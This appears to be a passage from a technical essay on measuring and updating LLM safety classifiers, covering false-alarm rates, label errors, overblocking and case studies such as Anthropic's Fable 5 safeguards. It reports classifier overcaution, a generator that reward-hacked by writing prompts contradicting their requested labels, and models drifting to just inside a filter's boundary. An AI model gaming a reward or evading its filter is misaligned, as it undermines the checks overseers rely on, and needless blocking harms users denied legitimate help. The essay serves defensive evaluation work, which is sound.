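| F1 on the million requests | 0.037 | 0.010 |

The new version catches 4 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 15,000 more benign ones. The benchmark doesn't show this because half its cases are harmful, so a percentage point of recall counts about as much as a percentage point of false alarms. The traffic has 9,999 benign requests for every harmful one, so a percentage point of false alarms affects far more requests than a percentage point of recall.

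### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A fairer test compares both versions at the same false-positive rate. The developer runs each version over a large sample of benign requests, finds the threshold at which it flags, say, 0.5% of them, and measures recall on harmful test cases at that threshold.

This requires a numeric score, but many guards output words. Llama Guard's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", so *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to one local language context, uses that token's probability as the score.

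Two guards with almost the same F1 can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. Na compared LeanGuard with GuardReasoner-1B, whose F1 was less than a point lower. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful cases and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to GuardReasoner's scores bunching up near 0 and 1. If many benign prompts score as high as the harmful ones, no threshold can separate them, and rescaling doesn't help because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

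*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that average metrics often hide what happens at very low false-positive rates. It cites research on privacy attacks that looked strong by average accuracy but identified nobody at realistic thresholds.

Even a false alarm rate of 1% is high, since in the example above it would mean blocking 10,000 benign requests per million. But lower rates take much larger samples to measure. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 benign requests yields about 10 false alarms, and a developer who counts 10 can only conclude that the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%.

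### False alarms on real traffic

Real traffic is the best place to measure false alarms, and doing so takes little labelling. If a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 randomly chosen requests, and only about ten of the 100,000 are harmful, nearly everything it flagged is a false alarm. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same requests and read a sample of those that only the new version flags. In this example, a sample of 200 would most likely contain no harmful requests.

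A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one harmful request, which is too few to measure recall, so the developer has to measure it on harmful cases collected elsewhere.

Public collections are a poor substitute for the product's own traffic, because they differ so much from one another. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a guard that reads the chat model's internal states, tested several guards on Alpaca, a set of plain instructions written by a language model, and WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. One version of Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% of the Alpaca requests and 13.0% of the WildChat ones. Some of the WildChat requests may be harmful, so the false alarm rate there could be lower than 13.0%, but a developer who tested only on Alpaca would expect almost no false alarms.

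### Where current guards stand on benign look-alikes

Random traffic contains few benign requests that look harmful, so the developer also needs test sets of such requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that only the safe ones should count toward over-refusal. OR-Bench is a larger collection of prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals. PHTest has harmless requests, such as how to kill a mosquito, that contain alarming words.

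The table gives the share of benign prompts that each guard flags. The PHTest figures come from *Safety Reconstructed* and the others from *PGuard*.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 12.9% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 13.0% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 1.1% | 8.6% | 23.0% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 3.8% | 8.7% | not tested | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 7.7% | 0.3% | not tested | 10.3% |
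| PGuard (on Qwen3-8B) | 10.1% | 2.2% | not tested | 7.4% |

As of late 2026, good open guards still flag between almost none and a quarter of the benign prompts in these sets, and no guard is best on all of them. WildGuard flags the smallest share on XSTest and the largest on PHTest. A developer who tested WildGuard only on XSTest would think its overblocking was nearly solved.

The same kind of guard does much better on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* reports 5 false alarms each for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard out of 339 prompts, and 20 for Granite. But these guards detect harmful content rather than injections, so NotInject is a much harder test for injection detectors.

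A low false-alarm rate means little without the recall figure. ShieldGemma 27B flags only 2% of the PHTest prompts, the lowest rate of the 13 guards in that comparison, but at the same threshold its F1 averages 36 over six other test sets because it flags so little. Yet *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers from reasoning models, found that the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses. The two results may not conflict, since the test material differs and the settings may too, but neither supports calling ShieldGemma "lenient" or "strict" in general.

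Even figures for the same test set can be hard to compare. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, or 2.2%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a system with an 8B guard failed to answer 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts. The 35% includes refusals by the chat model behind the guard, so it reflects what users experience but can't be used to judge the guard alone.

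The test sets are also small. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that its guard, LR-Guard, flags 4.0% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (10 prompts), compared with 4.8% (12 prompts) for its teacher model. With a set this small, a measured rate of 4% is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 7%.

### Results by topic, language and source

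Damage from hard examples is usually concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, so an average can hide it. For example, the small HaloGuard model has a false-positive rate of 68.5% in Indian languages, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average of 23.9% across languages. The model's overall F1 of 86.1 also hides the problem, since it is about the same as that of a competing guard ten times the model's size.

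Topics need the same treatment, and a topic label alone isn't specific enough. In *PGuard*'s comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 0.95 on the biology prompts in SOSBench and 0.09 on those in WMDP, a set of exam-style questions about hazardous knowledge. Whether a guard should block an exam question is a policy choice, so the low WMDP score may reflect a different policy rather than a weakness in biology.

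Each group needs enough prompts to give a useful estimate. The 8B guard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had a false-refusal rate of 26% on 100 benign prompts, with a 95% interval from 18% to 35%. On 400 OR-Bench prompts, the interval was 30% to 40%. A hundred prompts per language are enough to detect a false-refusal rate of 68%, but not to distinguish 4% from 8%.

The developer should also keep some whole datasets out of training and use them for testing. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guards on seven safety datasets and kept two others for testing. The 8B Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 91.3 on unseen cases from the seven training datasets but only 36.9 on the other two. A different mix of harmful and benign cases can lower F1 by itself, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because an 8B Llama Guard with the same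 training fell only from 90.5 to 66.1. If the developer had instead split every dataset at random into training and test cases, the two classifiers would have looked about equally good.

If the training data contains counterfactual pairs, some pairs should be set aside for testing, with separate results for the harmful and benign halves. *Safety for Whom?* does this for a language model's refusals, with 1,539 prompts in each half. It also reports a flaw in its scoring script, which counts an answer as "not a refusal" if the model judging it produces garbled output. Such failures make over-refusal look lower than it is, so it is worth counting unreadable outputs separately.

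### Errors in the test labels

Labels in safety benchmarks are too unreliable for small differences in scores to be taken at face value. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with an English benchmark label. It compared each case with the developers' own written policy and judged the classifier wrong in 648 cases, the benchmark wrong in 731, and the remaining 41 ambiguous.

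Almost all the benchmark errors were safe prompts labeled harmful. The developers blamed the benchmark for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. The "harmful" prompts they considered safe included requests for a joke about men, 20 ways to say "I hate you", and a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels lowered the small model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. The false-positive rate fell mostly because more cases were now counted as benign, while the number of false alarms hardly changed.

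The small model misses 9.5% of the cases labelled harmful. If 77% of those misses are benchmark errors, about 7% of the "harmful" cases are actually benign, and a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have a measured recall of at most 93%. A classifier could reach 99% only by blocking benign content, such as jokes about men. A jump in recall after training on hard examples could therefore mean that the classifier has started to overblock.

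There is reason to be cautious about this review, though, because the developers applied the same policy they had used to generate the classifier's training data. If that policy is narrower than the benchmark's, reviewers who apply it will excuse misses and uphold false alarms, which is the pattern the developers found. For example, they cleared a prompt that asks, in Spanish, how to "stalk" Facebook photos, because looking at public photos is legal. Another company could reasonably want to block it. Simple favouritism is a less likely explanation, because the developers would then have excused the false alarms as well.

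They also reviewed only the cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. When both make the same mistake, the case counts as correct and nobody reads it. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test of 2,000 cases are wrong at random, and the classifier is right about 90% of the cases.

| | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured errors (190 real ones and 90 caused by wrong labels) | 280 | 14.0% |
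| After a perfect review of those 280 | 190 | 9.5% |
| True errors, including 10 where the label is wrong in the same way | 200 | 10.0% |
| After a review that excuses a fifth of the real errors | 152 | 7.6% |

Reviewing only the failures makes the classifier look slightly too good. Lenient reviewers inflate its scores more, and developers who grade their own classifier have an obvious reason to be lenient. HaloGuard's developers call their corrected scores conservative because they didn't review every failure, but leaving some failures unreviewed doesn't prevent either problem. They do publish the original scores next to the corrected ones, so readers can judge for themselves.

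Mo and colleagues relabelled all 32,460 of their cases rather than using a classifier to choose which ones to review. Three language models from different companies labelled each case as safe or unsafe and named the kinds of harm. All three agreed completely on 20,133 cases, and people decided the other 12,327. The disputed share, 38%, is high partly because cases went to a person even when the models disagreed only about the kind of harm. The weak point is the cases on which the models agreed, since all three could make the same mistake.

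A developer with less time can mix a few hundred of the classifier's failures with an equal number of randomly chosen cases where it agreed with the benchmark. People from outside the team then label all of them under the written policy, without seeing the benchmark's or the classifier's labels. The developer should finalize the policy and the corrected labels before anyone compares the old classifier with the new one.

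### Finding the cause

When the tests show damage, the easiest experiment is to move the threshold. In the opening example, the developer raises the new version's threshold until its false-positive rate on real traffic is back to 0.5%. If recall also returns to 95%, training has only shifted all the scores upwards. If recall is 97%, the new version is better and only needs the higher threshold. If recall is 90%, the classifier has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

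*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares an untouched guard with two fine-tuned versions on 105 harmful requests that a language model had answered. With thresholds that gave each guard a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat, the untouched guard caught 24% of the requests, and the fine-tuned versions caught 89% and 88%. The untouched guard caught only 68% even at a 10% false-positive rate, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement.

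But the fine-tuned versions flagged 9.4% and 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 0.4% for the untouched guard. All three had the same false-positive rate on everyday conversations from WildChat, so a developer who checked only those would have seen only the improvement. The second version is still a better classifier than the untouched guard. At thresholds where each flagged 8% to 9% of XSTest, the second version caught 90% of the harmful requests, compared with 62% for the untouched guard.

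If moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, the developer can retrain the classifier in three ways and see which changes remove the damage. One run leaves out the hard examples. Another replaces them with randomly chosen real prompts in the same styles, with the same numbers of harmful and benign cases. The third keeps the hard examples, after people have checked and corrected their labels.

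| Cause | Symptom | Move the threshold | Leave out the hard set | Use a random set | Correct the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set too low | More catches and more false alarms on every kind of prompt | Gone | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Wrong labels | Confident errors on particular kinds of request | Remains | Gone | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| One-sided data | False alarms on look-alikes in one style, topic or language | Remains | Gone | Remains | Remains |
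| Source shortcut | Good results on generated prompts, poor results on real ones | Remains | Gone | Gone | Remains |
| Collapse | Nearly the same score for every prompt | Remains | Gone | Usually gone | Remains, unless wrong labels caused it |

The table shows what should happen to the damage if it has only one cause and the threshold stays the same in the retraining runs. If the damage remains after retraining without the hard set, something else that changed caused it, such as the threshold, the base model or the rest of the training data.

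Of the causes in the table, only one-sided data should make a random set do roughly as much harm as the hard set, as happened in Gupta and colleagues' refusal training.

A source shortcut and a collapse respond similarly to retraining, but the developer can tell them apart by the classifier's scores. A collapsed classifier can't separate harmful from benign prompts of any origin, so at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches only about 1% of the harmful ones. A classifier with a source shortcut still does well on prompts from the generator that wrote its training data. The developer can confirm the shortcut by having that generator reword real test prompts without changing their meaning. If many verdicts change, the classifier is reacting to the style.

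Three runs of each kind of retraining would take about three days for a classifier the size of the small HaloGuard model.

When the damage has several causes, each experiment removes only part of it. It makes sense to correct the labels before adjusting the balance, because relabelling changes the balance. If a set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 "benign" hard examples, and 200 of the benign ones turn out to be harmful, relabelling leaves 1,200 harmful examples and 800 benign ones. The developer then needs 400 more benign look-alikes to make the set even again.

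## Updating a classifier after new failures are found

A classifier that passes every test before release will still make mistakes afterwards, because users and attackers write prompts that no test contained. Developers therefore update it in rounds. In each round, they collect the latest version's mistakes, have a language model write variants of each one, label the results, retrain the classifier and release it.

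Reports of failures usually come from two groups. Red-teamers, who attack the system on the developer's behalf, report harmful requests that the classifier allowed. Ordinary users complain about harmless requests that it blocked, but rarely report that their own harmful requests succeeded. An update based on reports from only one group therefore adds either only harmful examples or only benign ones.

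### How damage builds up from round to round

Suppose 10% of fictional-scene prompts are harmful in real use, and the training set matches this with 50 harmful and 450 benign prompts in that style. In each round, red-teamers find a new attack in this style, and the developer adds 200 harmful variants of it and no benign prompts. The balancing formula gives k, the number of false alarms the classifier treats as equal to one miss.

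| Round | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | k | The classifier blocks if the true chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 450 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 250 | 450 | 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 450 | 450 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 650 | 450 | 13 | 7% |

Each batch looks reasonable on its own, and a developer who compares each version only with the previous one may miss the drift. Adding 1,800 benign prompts in the same style every round would keep k at 1. If the developer can accept the value k has after the first round, which is 5, adding 360 per round will keep it at 5.

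Wrong labels multiply when the language model writes variants. Suppose the developer labels 200 new failures, gets 2% of them wrong, and has the model write 50 variants of each. The 10,000 variants then include 200 wrong labels, which is still only 2%. But all 200 come from the same four requests, and for those four kinds of request every new label is wrong. (Edits that accidentally change the correct label add more errors.)

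The next round of mining won't find consistent labeling mistakes, because the classifier has learned them. If the developer uses the classifier to help label new data, the new labels will repeat those mistakes. A second reviewer can check the 200 original examples in an afternoon, before anyone expands the set.

### When people write the attacks

Before guard models were common, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from the Worst*, had trained annotators write posts to fool a hate speech classifier, and retrained it after each of four rounds. The annotators produced about 40,000 posts, of which 54% were hateful and about 15,000 were edited versions of other posts. The share of posts that fooled the current model fell from about 55% in the first round to about 28% in the fourth.

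Models trained on the later rounds also did better on HateCheck, which includes harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, so they hadn't improved just by flagging more. But the annotators' instructions changed between rounds and each round added data, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from having annotators attack an updated model.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) isolated that effect better in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their models judged whether one text follows from another, a task unrelated to safety. They ran 20 rounds in which annotators tried to fool the latest model, and collected comparison data from annotators who didn't. On a test set compiled by experts, models trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the comparison data. Some earlier projects, with only one to three rounds, had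 fixed certain kinds of error without improving results on non-adversarial tests.

The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and grammar than the ordinary ones, so repeated rounds don't have to make the data less varied. People will look for new attacks when the model already detects their old ones, but a language model prompted to write 200 variants of one attack mostly repeats it.

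### When a generator is rewarded for fooling the classifier

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to automate the writing of adversarial prompts. They first trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on three cleaned public datasets. To choose hard examples, they dropped the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, then kept those with above-average loss from the rest. They fine-tuned a 7B language model on these examples, used it to write 10,000 new prompts, and trained the classifier on those prompts.

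They then used reinforcement learning to train the generator against the classifier. They told the generator to write either a safe or an unsafe prompt, and its reward was the classifier's loss on that prompt. They mainly aimed to improve on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

| Training | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Prompts from the fine-tuned generator added | 0.572 | 0.783 |
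| Generator also trained against the classifier | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same, a second time | 0.470 | 0.694 |

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate harmful from benign prompts across all thresholds. After the first batch of generated prompts, AUPR rose while F1 fell. The classifier had become better at ranking prompts, but its threshold was in the wrong place, and moving it might have been enough to fix the drop in F1. By the last round, both measures were lower than at the start, so the ranking had become worse too.

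Ilin and colleagues read the generated text and found that the generator had learned to raise its reward by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and the reverse. This worked because the reward was the classifier's loss on the requested label. Suppose the label is "safe". A borderline prompt that the classifier gives a 0.6 probability of being harmful produces a reward of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. A plainly harmful prompt that the classifier correctly scores at 0.99 produces a reward of −ln 0.01, or 4.6. The better the classifier gets, the more the generator gains by writing text that contradicts its label. The researchers had guarded against such contradictions in their original data by dropping the examples with the highest loss, but they put no similar limit on the generator's reward.

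Apple reported no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier overblocked more. The first batch raised F1 on three other test sets. One of them, HarmBench, has no safe prompts, so its F1 depends only on recall, and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. F1 on HarmBench rose from 0.839 to 0.874, which means recall rose from about 72% to 78%. Overblocking could explain both the extra flags on HarmBench and the lower F1 on ToxicChat, where most prompts are benign, but a drop in recall could also explain the ToxicChat result.

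Filtering the generated prompts worked much better than the contest. In a separate experiment, keeping only the generated prompts whose vector representations were close to those of real ToxicChat prompts raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. Choosing training data that resembles the test set inflates the score, but a developer can use the same method to select prompts that resemble the product's own traffic, which the classifier has to handle.

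### From 44% refusals to a usable classifier

Anthropic's work on its own classifiers shows that a later version can undo severe overblocking. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers largely on text that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

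An improved version with the same coverage had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic, and fewer of the red-teamers' sampled prompts succeeded against it. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that this increase was not statistically significant.

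Sharma and colleagues changed several things at once. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, generated more training data, and added more ways of translating, rewording and disguising it. They also reset the thresholds, which had been set to favour catching attacks in the prototype. Some of the drop from 44% to 1.74% must have come from the new thresholds, but no experiment shows how much.

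In their smaller experiments, classifiers trained without the examples written from the list of permitted content caught far fewer attacks, even though the training data still included a fixed pool of ordinary benign text. Including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Benign training data can therefore improve detection, because a classifier that gives harmless requests lower harm scores can use a lower threshold without blocking more of them. The list covered everyday chemistry, harmless topics unrelated to chemistry, and harmful topics outside the policy, such as making a fake ID. Leaving out any of these made the classifiers worse.

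They also tried data from automated red-teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks. This data improved the classifiers for the broader weapons policy. They left it out of the chemical weapons classifier's training after preliminary experiments, because its "benign" examples were so close to the forbidden categories that the labels became noisy. Hard examples that helped under one policy would have been harmful under another, which is a good reason to recheck old examples whenever the policy changes.

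In other preliminary work, researchers found categories of harmless request that the previous version of the classifier had refused too often, added them to the list of permitted categories, and retrained, which reduced false positives. Adding a category produces many different prompts, so it should narrow the training data less than copying one complaint 50 times.

Despite the low average, the chemical weapons classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test with graduate-level questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a general exam-style test. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the chat model itself refused.

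The next generation reduced refusals mainly through its design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and a more accurate one judges only what the first flags. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without blocking anyone. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which the classifier scores live requests but its verdicts don't affect users.

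### The updates to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's update to Claude Fable 5's safeguards is the best-documented recent case of a company updating a safety classifier in public. Soon after the model launched in June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and by June 30 it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also flagged benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often, so outsiders can't judge how much the update disrupted legitimate work.

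The August update instead made the classifier less restrictive. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data made from the rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks (requests that the system hands to a less capable model) fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly go through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

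Anthropic had blocked almost all of biology on purpose, so part of the 85% drop in fallbacks came from a decision to allow more, rather than from correcting classification errors. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no recall figure.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic chose an even wider safety margin for it because the model was better at cybersecurity, yet its system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", so blocking a harmless request inside the margin doesn't count as one. Users could therefore see more blocks even as the false-positive rate falls. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

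Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers Fable 5.2 and describes the same safeguards for all three versions. It tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology research. As of September 2026, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which implies that cybersecurity had a higher rate. The page gives no figures for Fable 5.2, so there is no public evidence that Fable 5.2's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5.1's.

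### Why Anthropic blocks more than it needs to

Anthropic's main argument for a wide margin is that dangerous and harmless requests in these fields often look the same. Defenders and attackers both search code for vulnerabilities, and vaccine researchers grow the pathogens they want to prevent. A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will therefore miss some harmful ones. Anthropic also expects the margin to limit the harm from minor jailbreaks, since someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. In its August post, the company said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) at launch that the company knew the classifiers would block some benign requests at first.

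In a more detailed account of the cybersecurity rules, Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a large fraction of the tasks it considers low-risk, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The classifiers are not meant to block benign uses such as debugging and secure coding, but Anthropic expects the margin to block some of these too.

*False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes complaints from programmers who use C, C++ and Rust. Words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file reportedly led to a block or a fallback, and in some cases the system wouldn't look for unused code without switching models. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so Rust programmers can hardly avoid it.

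At launch, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Hacker News (2026). That figure includes correct blocks, so wrong blocks affected a smaller share of sessions. But an average over all users doesn't reflect the experience of a Rust programmer who triggers the classifier every day.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version for selected organizations, have the same weights. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents working in a command line, and that Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. The safeguards may have interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because a weaker model that takes over can still solve some of them.

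None of this shows that bad training examples damaged the classifiers, because a deliberately wide margin would produce the same complaints even if every label were right. Still, the reports about single words resemble the trigger-word bias in prompt-injection detectors, and SC Media reports that the training data included rule-breaking cybersecurity exchanges and attacks from automated red-teamers. That data would be one-sided if it included few benign prompts in the same style. But Anthropic hasn't published the data, and nobody outside the company can run the tests that would distinguish a deliberately wide margin from a boundary shift.

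The June update is closest to the pattern in the table of rounds, because a fix for one kind of attack caused more false alarms on ordinary coding. But the increase may just be the result of Anthropic accepting a lower threshold. The August update is more encouraging because it used new rules and new data, and the classifier reportedly got better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones.

### When the guarded model changes

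A classifier can get worse without anyone retraining it, because its errors also depend on the text it judges. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that when a developer trains a language model to avoid triggering its own safety filter, the model's answers will move to just inside the filter's boundary, where most of the filter's false positives and false negatives occur.

Models were rewarded for answers far from the classifier's boundary on either side. With the filter in place, the average harmfulness score of one 7B model fell from 0.19 to 0.04, and its helpfulness hardly changed. The comparison was with the original models, so it doesn't show that training against a filter causes the drift. It's still a good reason to retest the classifier whenever the chat model behind it changes.

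### A release procedure

The most useful precaution is to freeze the test sets before the first round of updates. One test set should contain past attacks, grouped by type. Sharma and colleagues recommend such regression tests because a new version can look better overall but be much weaker than the previous one against one type of jailbreak. A second set should contain random benign traffic, and a third should contain benign examples that resemble harmful ones, covering each style, topic and language that matters to the product. A failure and all its variants should go in the same split, as with HaloGuard's pairs.

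Frozen test sets go out of date, so in each round the developer should add a new part, leave the old parts unchanged, and report results for each part separately. The developer should also hold one test set back until the final decision, because the best score among several candidates is partly due to luck.

Next, the developer sets a limit on false positives before seeing any results. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within fixed limits. On WildChat, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations, and the total rate on single requests could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, they could raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

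The limit on the classifier's false-positive rate has to stay fixed across updates. If each version may instead add 0.1 percentage points to its predecessor's rate, ten updates can add a full point without breaking the rule. Each important group of users also needs its own fixed limit.

A developer who wants a safety margin should write down which requests it covers, why, and when someone will review it. Reviewers can then sort a sample of blocked requests into harmful requests, requests inside the margin, and mistakes. If the mistakes increase while the written margin stays the same, the developer should check the training data and the threshold.

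The new version should first run in shadow mode alongside the old one, without blocking anyone. It can then go live for a small part of the traffic. Suppose a service with a million requests a day sends 1% of them to the new version and expects it to flag 0.5% of those. That makes about 50 flags a day, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 65 or so. A count of 80 on the first day would be a clear warning that the new version flags more than expected. The count doesn't include harmful requests that the new version misses, so red-teamers should attack it during the same period.

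Users have to be able to see that the classifier has acted. They can't report a wrong block that looks like a poor answer, so a hidden safeguard deprives the developer of its best source of hard negatives. Fable 5 at first had safeguards that made it less helpful with some AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic apologized and made them visible after an outcry, as Simon Willison reported. Each release also needs a version number and a date, so that test results can be matched to a version. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so a test run with them on may not match a later one.

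Finally, the developer needs to be able to return to the previous classifier. This means keeping it ready to run, along with its thresholds and exact training data, and deciding in advance which measured results will trigger the return. If the main classifier was updated to block an urgent attack, returning to the previous version would let that attack through again. The developer can therefore more safely block a newly reported attack with a small separate classifier, which can be switched off without changing the main one, until the main classifier gets a full update with checked labels and benign look-alikes.
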